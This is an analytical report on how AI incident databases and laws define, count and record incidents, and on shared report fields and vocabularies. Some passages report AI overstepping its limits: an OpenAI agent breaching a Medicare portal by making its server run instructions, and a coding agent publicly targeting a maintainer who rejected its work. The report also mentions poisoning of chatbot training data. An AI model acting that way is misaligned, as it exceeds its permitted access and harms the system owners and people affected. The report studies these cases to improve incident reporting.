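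Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. The model made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting interface, without an account or password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned. Staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays on the government's side.

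AIID's definition easily covers this case because it accepts alleged harm and near harm. The ISO draft's definition also covers it. Under the OECD's definitions, whether the breach is an incident depends on what the files contained. If they contained personal information, exposing it could violate people's rights, which would make the breach an incident. If they contained only unpublished statistics, a coder might treat the intrusion itself as harm to property, or might classify the event as a hazard. AIAAIC's definition requires an event to be public, so the breach didn't qualify for most of the summer, when it was not yet public.

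The legal definitions probably don't cover the breach. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it caused a death, an injury or a serious and irreversible disruption, or that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Australia's prime minister raised the case in a speech at the United Nations, but OpenAI may not have had to report it in California or the EU. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have missed it by more than a week, even counting from the discovery in August.

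Lawyers are still working out which events count as incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### A near miss

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a nurse notices before giving it to the patient. AIID and the ISO draft would both call this an incident, and the OECD would call it a hazard. The event wouldn't meet the EU's or California's definition, since nobody came to harm and the system didn't deceive its developer. AIAAIC accepts potential harm, but it wouldn't include an error that the nurse quietly corrected, because it requires the event to become public and take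 the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

AIID has a separate category for risks that have not yet led to an event, even a near miss. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls these risks *issues*. One of its examples is research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. The weakness is an issue because nobody has yet exploited it.

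The OECD's "hazard" category covers both near misses and AI-related risks, and no AIID category matches it. AIID would class some OECD hazards as incidents (the overdose) and others as issues at most (Musk's warning about AI wiping out humanity). Merging the databases by the word "incident" would mix AIID's near misses with the OECD's actual harms. Separating them requires each record to show whether anything happened and whether it caused harm.

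### One fraud, thousands of victims

If criminals use a voice-cloning tool to impersonate bank staff and defraud 5,000 people in the same way, the definitions give little guidance on how many incidents to count. Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures among the field's open problems.

AIID's answer is the *variant*, which McGregor and colleagues define as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. In 2022 they expected generative AI to send the number of incidents almost straight up. Variants would let AIID collect many examples of one failure, which developers could use in safety tests, without giving each a full entry. This is how the count for the imaginary fraud could change:

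| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| One incident per victim | 5,000 incidents |
| AIID's definitions, if the criminals used one tool | 1 incident and 4,999 variants |
| AIID's definitions, if they used three tools | 3 incidents and 4,997 variants |
| OECD's definition, treating the fraud as a "series of events" | 1 incident |
| AIM's software, if the press covers four waves of victims in different months | About 4 incidents |
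| EU or California law, judging each fraud separately | Probably 0 |

If a newspaper article warns that such frauds are spreading but describes no specific case, AIID would classify it as an issue, not an incident.

Whether a fraud counts as one incident or three depends on which tools the criminals used, and the victims are unlikely to know. The number of people harmed is often easier to establish. If databases recorded it separately from the number of incidents, a reader could see that two databases with very different incident totals were describing the same fraud.

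### Testing criteria on ten incidents

Counting rules also affect whether anyone acts on a harm. Gomez and colleagues designed a set of criteria for *escalation*, meaning the decision to bring an incident to international attention, and tried it on ten cases. They began with 27 candidate factors from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor works through in order:

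1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Is the event in scope?
3. Does it call for immediate escalation, for example because a model helped with a chemical or biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
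7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

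The five incidents classified as "escalate" were a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a large number of sexualised deepfakes from Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked effort to plant disinformation in chatbots' training data. The two classified as "alert" were an exposed database at Moltbook (a platform for AI agents) and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

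The other three cases were classified as "discard". In an alleged ricin plot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Military targeting systems were out of scope because the criteria defer to laws that exclude them. In the last case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the attack. AIID has records for the military systems and the school shooting, so a merged database that used these criteria to define incidents would lose those records.

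The cases don't match AIID's records one to one either. The influence campaign corresponds to four AIID records, one of which, 968, also corresponds to the disinformation case.

The criteria worked best on single, severe events with a clear link to AI. They were harder to apply to harms that build up. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, and the case reached "escalate" only because the researchers assessed the images together. Neither this case nor the one about psychological harm reached level 4, the threshold for severe harm, in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have relied on the researchers' judgement as well as the written criteria.

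Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current rules miss incidents:

- **They usually wait for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon but have no way of seeing what that person does next.
- **They assess incidents one at a time.** The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, by contrast, require them to add up related computer failures that share a root cause.
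- **Their thresholds can be impractical.** Some are too vague to test. Others are so high that a cyber breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below them.
- **They expect an event with a beginning and an end.** OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That is a continuing condition, with no single incident to report.

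One proposal for continuing harms is to follow the approach financial firms already use for fraud losses. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report when the rate rose above a set tolerance. They would need shared definitions before anyone could choose the tolerance, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.

The study is better evidence of how such criteria can fail than of how often the laws fail, because the researchers chose the ten incidents and tested their own criteria on them. Their conclusions about the EU and California come mainly from reading the legal texts alongside the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

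### One legal definition or several

Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments will eventually have to reconcile their definitions. They are less concerned about competing taxonomies, which can answer different questions about the same incident. A legal definition, however, determines what a company must do. A company could have to report the same critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and might also have to work out whether it meets the EU's quite different test.

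The OECD wants common terms but leaves more room for differences. Perset and Aranda intend their definitions to work across borders while letting each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. They point out that seriousness depends heavily on context, and that only some countries treat elections as critical infrastructure. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article, also argues that regulators need common reference points to work together but don't need identical laws.

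Some definitions are already converging. New York adopted California's, and the OECD aligned its definition of "serious AI incident" with the EU's proposal. The ISO draft instead defines incidents broadly and specifies what a report should contain, but leaves open who must report, when and to whom. That is probably enough for merging records, since California and the EU can keep different duties as long as each record includes the facts on which both definitions depend. Companies would still face the conflicting duties that worry Sidhu and colleagues.

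### What identifiers for definitions would do

Each definition could have a persistent identifier, and each record could list the definitions that its event meets. The record of the Medicare breach would list AIID's and the ISO draft's definitions, and note that it is uncertain whether the breach meets the OECD's. Software could then find every event in the databases that meets the OECD's definition of an incident, and leave out AIID's near misses. A hospital safety researcher could search only for near misses.

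The identifier would have to point to a particular version of the text. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's clause on stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as requiring death or bodily injury, while Gomez and colleagues quote it as also covering property damage. A theft that caused only property damage would be reportable only under the second wording, and a link to the exact text would let a coder check the wording.

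The record should also identify who made each judgement. A volunteer editor can usually tell from a news article whether a person died, but not whether a model deceived its developer, because the evidence for that is in the developer's logs. If a record has no identifier for California's definition, either somebody checked and found that the event didn't qualify or nobody checked, and software must be able to distinguish the two.

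An identifier cannot recover an event that nobody recorded. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. They also note that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and have the least incentive to report it. Regulators may also keep the reports they receive confidential. A search of a regulator's data could therefore return no near misses even if many had occurred.

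Suppose two countries each have 10 serious incidents and 200 near misses in a year. In the first, volunteers find 8 serious incidents and 60 near misses. In the second, the law covers only serious incidents, and companies report 9. The merged database shows 68 events in the first country and 9 in the second, so the first looks more than seven times as dangerous. Filtering for serious incidents gives a fair comparison, 8 to 9, but discards the 60 near misses the volunteers found. The other 340 near misses were never in either database.

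## Choosing a common set of report fields

Record keepers that disagree about which events count as incidents can still use the same fields to describe them. A volunteer database and a regulator might both record when an event happened, what harm it caused and which AI system was involved, even if only one of them counts near misses as incidents. Several organisations are now writing schemas that define common fields, and most of these schemas build on one that the OECD published in 2025.

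### From 88 candidate fields to 29

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 candidate fields drawn from four existing schemes. Three belong to the OECD: a framework for classifying AI systems, a portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions, and AIM. The fourth is AIID.

The OECD team kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four schemes, such as country and industry. It then added 19 others that it considered essential for understanding an incident, such as who is reporting it.

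| Group of fields | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic facts about the incident and the report | 14 | 9 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 |
| People affected and AI principles | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Training data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **88** | **29** |

The cuts fell most heavily on technical detail. The 25 candidate fields about data and models became four, which record whether the incident involved the training data, the model or several interacting AI systems, and how the system is licensed. This suits members of the public, who rarely know more than that, but gives engineers little help in finding the cause.

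Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident (for example, as a direct cause or a contributing factor)
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. This makes databases harder to merge, because these details best show whether two records describe the same event. A valid report about the hospital AI that recommends ten times the correct dose could consist of just a short description, a link to an article and the labels "hazard" and "physical". If a second report described a similar near miss, its mandatory fields might not show whether it came from the same hospital.

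Perset and colleagues allow other organisations to make more fields mandatory in their reporting forms, so a regulator could require the date and country without abandoning the framework. They also urge countries to agree on fields before setting up reporting systems, because changing them later would be costly. The slow move to E2B(R3) in drug safety suggests they are right.

### The ISO/IEC draft

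In spring 2025 the OECD asked the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into a standard. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* gives the project's original title, which matched the OECD's. The title is now "Data elements for reporting AI system incidents", which fits better because the document does not specify who must report or when.

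The working draft that Garris presents has 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's framework. The draft's elements fall into five groups: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other information. The drafters want to stay compatible with the OECD's fields, so a report in the OECD's format should fit into the new format with some fields left blank.

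They have also compared their draft with existing schemas for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and unsafe consumer products. They aim to complement those schemas by describing the AI system and the harm in more depth. A hospital that reports a faulty device to a medical regulator might then add the AI fields to that report instead of completing a second form.

According to ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, the project was still at the working-draft stage in June 2026. Three more rounds of drafts come before publication, which ISO aims for in October 2027. A database that adopted the 36 elements today would probably have to revise them.

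### ETSI's directory

In March 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published a specification for sharing AI incident information. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory of places to find such information.

Each entry in the directory has five required fields: the version of the format, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. A resource can be a database, a technical specification, a source of supplementary information or another directory. Directories can list and copy each other, so anyone can run one without the need for a central list. ETSI borrowed this design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities.

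If AIID and AIM each had an entry, a program could start from any linked directory and find both. This would help with joint search, but the program would still need to know how each database organises its records. An optional field records who may use the resource, so a regulator could list a confidential database and mark it "members only". ETSI's example directory lists only the specification's first two parts and a collection of known resources whose address is still marked "TBD".

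### ETSI's incident record

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the record in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. The record has the OECD's 29 fields plus one for the record format's version. It requires the version field and the OECD's seven mandatory ones.

The main text of the specification lists the values that each field may take. Annex A then sets out the same fields as a schema for software to check records against. The two don't fully agree:

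| Field | Values in the main text | Values in Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Eight fixed English labels, or free text | The same eight labels only |
| Severity | Four fixed English labels, or free text | The same four labels only |
| Industry | Code numbers from ISIC, the UN's classification of industries | Any text |
| AI task | Seven fixed English labels, or free text | The same seven labels only |

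None of these fields uses persistent identifiers. "Psychological" in an ETSI record is an English word with no link to a definition. The industry field comes closest, because an ISIC code has the same meaning in every language and the UN maintains the list. But Annex A also allows the word "hospitals" in place of a code, and the record has no field for the edition of ISIC, although the UN revises the list from time to time.

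ETSI also changed some of the OECD's lists. The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", even though Part 1 defines an AI disaster. The list of tasks omits "content generation", the obvious choice for the sexualised images from Grok. In the field for quantifying harm, ETSI replaced "number of affected stakeholders" with the vague word "quantification", which makes it harder to compare databases that count incidents differently.

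These changes look like editing mistakes, since another annex reprints the OECD's lists in full. They would still affect any software that followed the specification.

Annex A also has more basic problems. The printed code lacks some commas and quotation marks, so software can't load it, and the web address that should identify the schema is a placeholder. The punctuation would be quick to fix. A harder problem is that the main text allows a record to have several harm types, while Annex A allows only one. AIM's entry on New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok has two, psychological harm and violation of rights, so converting it to the Annex A format would mean dropping one of them.

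Part 1 defines an identifier for each incident, but Part 2 provides no field to put it in.

### The EU's templates and CSET's proposal

The EU has one reporting template for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is the draft template for high-risk systems. According to *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, the template has five sections, and the first two cover administrative information and the AI system.

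The administrative section contains several fields that the OECD's framework lacks. A company names the national authority receiving the report and gives that authority's reference number for the incident. It states when it detected the incident and when it realised the incident had to be reported. It also marks the report as initial, follow-up or final.

These fields make sense for a regulator, which needs the dates to check whether the company met its deadline. It also needs the type of report because the AI Act allows companies to send an incomplete report first. A volunteer working from a newspaper article could fill in almost none of these fields.

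In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The most practical way to do that would be to share a core set of fields with the OECD and add legal fields separately.

The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, which have a separate template. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates that template to 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow a commitment in the EU's code of practice for such models. According to act legal, the Commission reassures companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

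With two templates, one event in the EU could produce two differently organised reports. If a recruitment tool built on another company's model discriminated against thousands of applicants, the tool's provider might report it on the high-risk template and the model's developer might use the other. Someone would have to match the fields before combining the reports.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a standard template for mandatory reports and wants the same components to inform voluntary and citizen reports. This would make reports from different sources easier to combine. But a company with full access to its logs can answer questions that a citizen with a screenshot can't, so a shared template would need to allow many fields to be left blank.

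### A crosswalk to ETSI's record

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the fields of one schema to those of another. This one shows what happens to eight pieces of information when somebody converts records from AIID, the OECD's framework and the EU's high-risk template to ETSI's format:

| Information | Source | Place in ETSI's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | OECD | Title | Survives |
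| Industry, as ISIC codes | OECD | Industry, as ISIC codes | Survives |
| Developer and deployer, in separate fields | AIID | One field for both | Loses detail |
| Start and end dates of the incident | EU | Date of first occurrence | Loses detail |
| Severity of "disaster" | OECD | "Serious incident" is the nearest label | Loses detail |
| AI task of "content generation" | OECD | No close label | Loses detail |
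| Date the company realised it had to report | EU | None | No counterpart |
| Initial, follow-up or final report | EU | None | No counterpart |

Only the title and industry carry over intact. The converter could put everything else in ETSI's free-text field for additional information, where a reader could find it but software couldn't reliably filter or count it.

The converted record may look complete even though information is missing. If its organisation field lists a hospital and a software company, a reader can't tell which built the system and which used it. Nobody could convert the record back to AIID's format without returning to the sources. The converter should therefore keep the original values or a link to them, much as E2B keeps a reporter's own words alongside the MedDRA code.

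Losing the report type could distort incident totals. Suppose ten companies each send an initial, a follow-up and a final report about a different incident. If the conversion discards the report type and the authority's reference number, the merged database may show 30 incidents instead of 10.

### What banks do

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, payment outages and other failures at banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, addressed it with a common format, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). FIRE defines 87 fields, but each authority still decides which incidents a bank must report and how quickly.

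One field lists which authorities' rules an incident triggered and why. In the FSB's example, a bank reports to "Authority X" because it expects to lose more than $1 million. The bank could add a second authority that requires a report for a different reason, and send the same document to both. An AI incident record could use this field to show that the theft of a model met California's definition but not the EU's.

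FIRE also has two fields for severity. The first holds the bank's own rating, such as "Severity 2". For the second, the bank chooses from a common six-step scale from "nil" to "extreme". Using both preserves the bank's judgement and still lets an authority compare incidents across banks.

For some classifications, such as the type of institution, FIRE lets the bank choose the vocabulary. The bank names a classification scheme, then gives a value from it, and can list several of these pairs. An AI incident record could hold AIM's and AIID's harm categories side by side in the same way.

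The FSB also found that authorities often confused an incident with its cause. They might list "phishing" as a type of incident, although phishing is how an attacker gets in and the incident is what follows, such as a data breach. FIRE therefore has separate fields for the incident and its cause, and a bank can give the cause after it has investigated. The OECD's field for the AI system's role could also be split. Its options "direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe how much the system contributed, while "human error" describes what went wrong.

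Software can check many of these fields. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025) includes a data dictionary, validation rules and an example in XBRL, a standard language for digital business reports. For instance, the rules would reject a report in which the bank detected an incident before it occurred. Similar checks would catch some mistakes in AI incident records, but not a wrong date that is plausible.

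Authorities and companies took 18 months to develop FIRE. The consultation draft (FSB, 2024) had 48 essential fields and 51 optional ones. The final version also has 48 essential fields but only 39 optional ones, after what the FSB (2025) describes as an effort to streamline reporting.

FIRE is good evidence that regulators can agree on fields without agreeing on what to report. It is weaker evidence that regulators will use those fields, because adoption is voluntary and the FSB doesn't plan to review it until 2027. Authorities that want to align fully must also give up any extra fields. Banks have an advantage over most people who report AI incidents, because they describe failures in their own systems.

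### A proposed US programme

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a role in developing common terms. Three House members introduced the bill on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously that month and sent it to the full House, but it still had to pass both chambers before the president could sign it.

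NIST would bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to agree on definitions of terms such as "incident", "hazard" and "failure", and on taxonomies for classifying AI flaws. It would also set up a national database or adapt an existing one. But the database would record AI flaws, which are not the same as incidents.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow somebody to violate a policy, such as one on safety or security, so a flaw can exist without anyone having been harmed. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal other users' messages, that is a flaw. It becomes an incident in most databases only when the chatbot exposes someone's messages or comes close to doing so.

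The bill's provisions on incidents are much more tentative. NIST would convene people to consider a voluntary reporting process and assess whether it would be worth the cost. They would also try to distinguish safety incidents from security incidents. ETSI draws the same distinction and has planned a separate record format for security incidents.

The bill doesn't require the flaw database to be machine-readable either. NIST would only have to consider standards and best practices for machine-readability. The bill would probably help with merging incident databases mainly through its shared definitions. NIST would have up to three years after the bill became law to report to Congress on its progress.

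### Why identical fields can give different counts

Two databases that use the same fields and labels may still record values that aren't comparable, as ETSI's harm type field shows. Suppose two databases record the same 100 chatbot incidents, of which 60 caused only psychological harm, 15 only violated people's rights, and 25 did both. One database follows ETSI's main text and enters every harm that applies. The other follows Annex A, which allows one harm per record, and its editors choose the rights violation when an incident caused both.

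| Harm type | Database following the main text | Database following Annex A |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychological | 85 | 60 |
| Human or fundamental rights | 40 | 40 |
| **Sum of the two rows** | **125** | **100** |

The second database appears to show much less psychological harm, although the incidents are identical. Both databases could truthfully claim to follow ETSI's specification.

Labels can also have definitions that are hard to apply in other jurisdictions. ETSI takes its definition of a "serious incident" from the EU's AI Act, so it includes breaches of "obligations under Union law" that protect fundamental rights. An editor in Brazil would have to decide whether to ignore that clause, imagine that EU law applied or substitute Brazilian law. ETSI's definition of a "serious hazard" avoids this problem because it follows the OECD and refers to "applicable law", but this means the severity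 field uses different legal tests for serious incidents and serious hazards.

Fields with the same name sometimes record different things. Perset and colleagues describe AIM's severity field as covering mostly physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. The OECD's new severity field is meant to cover every kind of harm. If an AI system wrongly stopped thousands of families' benefits, the case could rank high on the OECD's scale but have no obvious place on AIM's.

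Blank fields are also ambiguous. The OECD's optional field for affected stakeholders includes "children" among its values. If 10 of 100 records list children and 50 leave the field blank, the true share of incidents that affected children could be from 10% to 60%. E2B reduces this uncertainty by letting senders state why some values are missing. But in at least one FIRE field, the one for a service's downtime, a blank can mean either that there was no downtime or that the question didn't apply.

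Databases that share fields also need to share instructions for filling them in. The instructions should state whether an editor may choose several values, what to do when the evidence is unclear, and how to mark a value as unknown. The disagreements in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's small trial suggest that the instructions also need testing on real cases.

### How many fields to require

The main argument for requiring few fields is that long forms discourage people from reporting. In the first hours of an incident, a bank's staff are trying to contain it and may not know what caused it, so FIRE requires more information in later reports. The *FIRE Field Reference* lists 19 essential fields in the initial report, 33 in an intermediate report and 48 in the final one.

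People outside the company may never learn the answers. If a form required a patient to state how autonomously a hospital's AI system operated, some patients would give up and others would guess. Guesses could do more damage than blanks, because nobody could later tell them from facts.

The argument for requiring many fields is that information is easiest to collect soon after the event. Later, the developer may have replaced the model or deleted its logs, and witnesses may have forgotten details. If a report omits the model version, investigators can't easily tell whether failures in several products have a common origin. Grouping related incidents under Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria requires this kind of information.

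Making a few fields mandatory and adding many optional ones may not work well, because optional fields often go unfilled. Few VigiBase reports include the patient's weight, for instance. CSET's harm taxonomy for AIID has 70 fields by the OECD's count, and nobody has applied it to the whole database.

A better approach is to vary the required fields by reporter and stage. A member of the public could describe what happened and provide any evidence. A company could also have to name the model version at the start, then add the cause and its corrective actions after investigating. The EU's template already allows for initial and final reports, and Perset and colleagues accept that policymakers may want extra details from those with "privileged access".

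The OECD's seven mandatory fields would be more useful for merging databases if they included the date and country, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. Most people who report an incident know roughly when and where it happened. Severity is harder for them to judge, and an editor can usually add it later from the description.

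## Giving category terms persistent identifiers

The label "Psychological" in ETSI's incident record would be more useful to other databases if it linked to a definition. Oceanographers, climate scientists and biologists already link their published categories to definitions. AI researchers have begun to do the same, but mostly to describe risks rather than record incidents.

### From a label to a FAIR term

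Suppose the keepers of several incident databases agree to share the category "psychological harm". Turning it into a FAIR term takes seven steps:

1. Give the category an identifier, such as 0000042, under a web address that the group controls. This number is *opaque*, meaning that nobody can tell from it what the category is.
2. Add a preferred label in each language, plus synonyms such as "emotional distress" to help people search.
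3. Write a definition and cite its source, so that coders can check borderline cases.
4. Link the category to broader and narrower ones. The OECD, for instance, treats psychological harm as a kind of harm to health.
5. Number each version of the vocabulary and keep the old versions online.
6. Publish a licence that lets anyone copy and use the terms.
7. Adopt a rule for retiring terms. The usual one is to leave the old term online, mark it as retired and point to its replacement.

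SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System) is a standard for publishing vocabularies in this form. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Here are three entries from an imaginary harm vocabulary:

```
harm:vocabulary
    a skos:ConceptScheme ;
    owl:versionInfo "2.0" ;
    dct:license spdx:CC-BY-4.0 .

harm:0000042
    a skos:Concept ;
    skos:inScheme harm:vocabulary ;
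    skos:prefLabel "Psychological harm"@en ,
                   "Préjudice psychologique"@fr ,
                   "Daño psicológico"@es ;
    skos:altLabel "Emotional distress"@en ;
    skos:definition "Harm to a person's mental health."@en ;
    dct:source harm:coding-manual ;
    skos:broader harm:0000003 ;
    skos:narrower harm:0000058 .

harm:0000017
    a skos:Concept ;
    skos:prefLabel "Mental harm"@en ;
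    owl:deprecated true ;
    dct:isReplacedBy harm:0000042 .
```

The prefix "harm:" stands for the vocabulary's web address. The first entry gives the vocabulary's version and licence, the second describes psychological harm, and the third is a retired term. SKOS supplies the labels, definitions and links between categories. The version, licence, source and retirement flag come from other standard vocabularies, so those lines start with different prefixes.

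An incident record needs to store only the identifier harm:0000042. A French website can then display "Préjudice psychologique", and a search for harm to health (0000003) can follow the links and find the record. If the group later renames the category, nobody has to edit the records.

Software can replace 0000017 with 0000042 automatically because the two terms mean the same thing. That wouldn't work if the group split psychological harm into two new categories. Someone would have to reread each old record to decide where it belonged, as with the African elephants.

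### Practice in marine, climate and biomedical science

The marine sciences have had a service of this kind for years. BARTOC, a register of vocabularies, illustrates the need for it with two datasets that a computer might have to combine. One has a column called "Temperature of the water column" and the other has a column called "water temperature".

The NERC Vocabulary Server supplies terms that both columns can link to. The British Oceanographic Data Centre (BODC) manages it, and the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) helps to fund it. In December 2022 the server held 291 vocabularies and 333,229 terms (Kokkinaki, 2022, *Introduction to the NERC Vocabulary Server (NVS)*). It publishes them in SKOS and lets programs query them directly (Kokkinaki, Luong and colleagues, 2021, *Applying VocPrez to operational semantic repositories*).

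BODC documents an address format in which each vocabulary has a short code, such as P03, followed by either a version number or the word "current". A scientist can therefore cite the exact version behind a published result, while a search tool can follow the latest one. Registered users can submit new terms (BODC, 2018). According to FAIR Vocabularies' *NERC Vocabulary Service*, the server keeps a permanent record of every change, and its licence lets anyone reuse the terms with credit. MedDRA's licence, by contrast, allows its terms to be shared only among subscribers.

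Climate scientists use readable names instead of numbers. The climate and forecast (CF) conventions define standard names such as "air_temperature" and "sea_surface_temperature", each with a description and a standard unit. Anyone who opens a data file can understand the names without looking up a code. When the maintainers change a name, they keep the old one as an alias so that old files still work. The NERC server also publishes the CF names with a code for each, so users can choose either.

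The OBO Foundry, a collaboration that sets shared rules for biomedical ontologies, requires opaque identifiers. In one of its ontologies, the Human Phenotype Ontology, HP:0001250 means "Seizure". The label used to be "Seizures", and the maintainers could change it without affecting patient data that used the identifier.

Opaque identifiers also remain valid through larger changes, such as moving a term to another branch. If an identifier contained the name of its parent category, the move would make it wrong. Using words in identifiers also favours one language and encourages coders to guess the meaning without reading the definition.

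The OBO Foundry also forbids reusing an identifier, even after a term is retired. Suppose the maintainers of the imaginary harm vocabulary reassigned 0000017 from "Mental harm" to "Loss of income". Every old record with that number would then appear to describe lost income, and no software would report an error. There is little reason to take that risk, since seven digits allow for nearly ten million terms.

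Opaque identifiers are harder for people to remember and for developers to use than addresses containing words, according to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO still accepts codes, and it advises against putting anything temporary in an address, such as the name of the current software or department. Readable identifiers work well if the words never change, but harm categories are newer and more disputed than air temperature, so their names will probably change often.

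### AIRO, VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

Most taxonomies of AI risk exist only as text in research papers, as Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. Their work includes two machine-readable ones, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR). Both draw on the EU's AI Act and international standards for AI and risk management.

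AIRO supplies the general structure. It has 56 classes, or kinds of thing, such as "AI system", "risk" and "impact". It also has 61 relations between them, such as "has risk", and three properties for simple values such as dates. VAIR adds 402 classes that are more specific.

VAIR describes the purposes of AI systems in much more detail than the harm they do. It lists 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk, but only five impacts and seven areas of impact. The harm taxonomy that researchers developed from AIAAIC's categories has nine top-level categories and 69 subcategories. Database maintainers who wanted to classify harms would therefore have to add many terms to VAIR.

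Both ontologies have permanent addresses through w3id, a free service that redirects a stable address to wherever the files currently are. Golpayegani and colleagues tested both with FOOPS!, an automated checker for the FAIR principles, and both received the maximum score.

AIRO and VAIR have since become part of the much larger Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* (Pandit, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a machine-readable vocabulary from a W3C community group. Anyone can join such a group, and the one behind DPV states that its vocabulary is not a W3C standard (DPVCG, 2022). Its members discussed the concepts from AIRO and VAIR before accepting them. According to W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, the concepts were added in version 2.1.

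Version 2.2 of DPV has 9,590 concepts, but 5,024 of them are places such as countries and regions. The section on risk has 550 terms and the one on AI has 211, according to W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.2* (2025).

DPV uses words in its identifiers, so changing a term's wording changes its identifier, as that changelog shows. Correcting the misspelling "Extorsion" to "Extortion" gave the term a new address and removed the old one. The maintainers also replaced "LoseReputation" with "ReputationalLoss", and "FavoriteColor" with its British spelling. In the risk section, 13 terms disappeared and 14 appeared, but only "DataLoss" was a new idea.

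The changelog describes the fix as simple because users only have to replace the old addresses with the new ones. It is simple for people who still maintain their data, but there may be nobody to update archived records. Suppose one database has 40 records with "Extorsion" and another has 25 with "Extortion". A search for the current term would find only 25 of the 65 records. With an opaque identifier, the maintainers would have corrected only the label, and the search would find all 65.

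### Encoding Uber's Real-Time ID case

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis tested the first version of AIRO in 2022 on two cases from the AIAAIC Repository. One, AIAAIC0756, concerns Uber's Real-Time ID, which uses facial recognition to check that the person using a driver's account is that driver. Drivers could lose their contract and licences if the system failed to recognise them twice in a row. It failed for several drivers from ethnic minorities.

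To encode a case, the researchers read the available documents and assign each fact to one of AIRO's classes. In the later version of the method, they then check whether VAIR has a more specific term and use that if it does. This is the 2022 encoding in simplified form:

| AIRO class | Value in the Uber case |
|---|---|
| Domain | Employment |
| Purpose | Identifying drivers to decide whether to end their contracts |
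| Application | Facial recognition |
| AI subject | Uber drivers from ethnic minorities |
| Risk source | Bias in training the algorithm |
| Risk | Inaccurate identification of these drivers |
| Consequence | The system fails to recognise some of them |
| Impact | Unfair dismissal |
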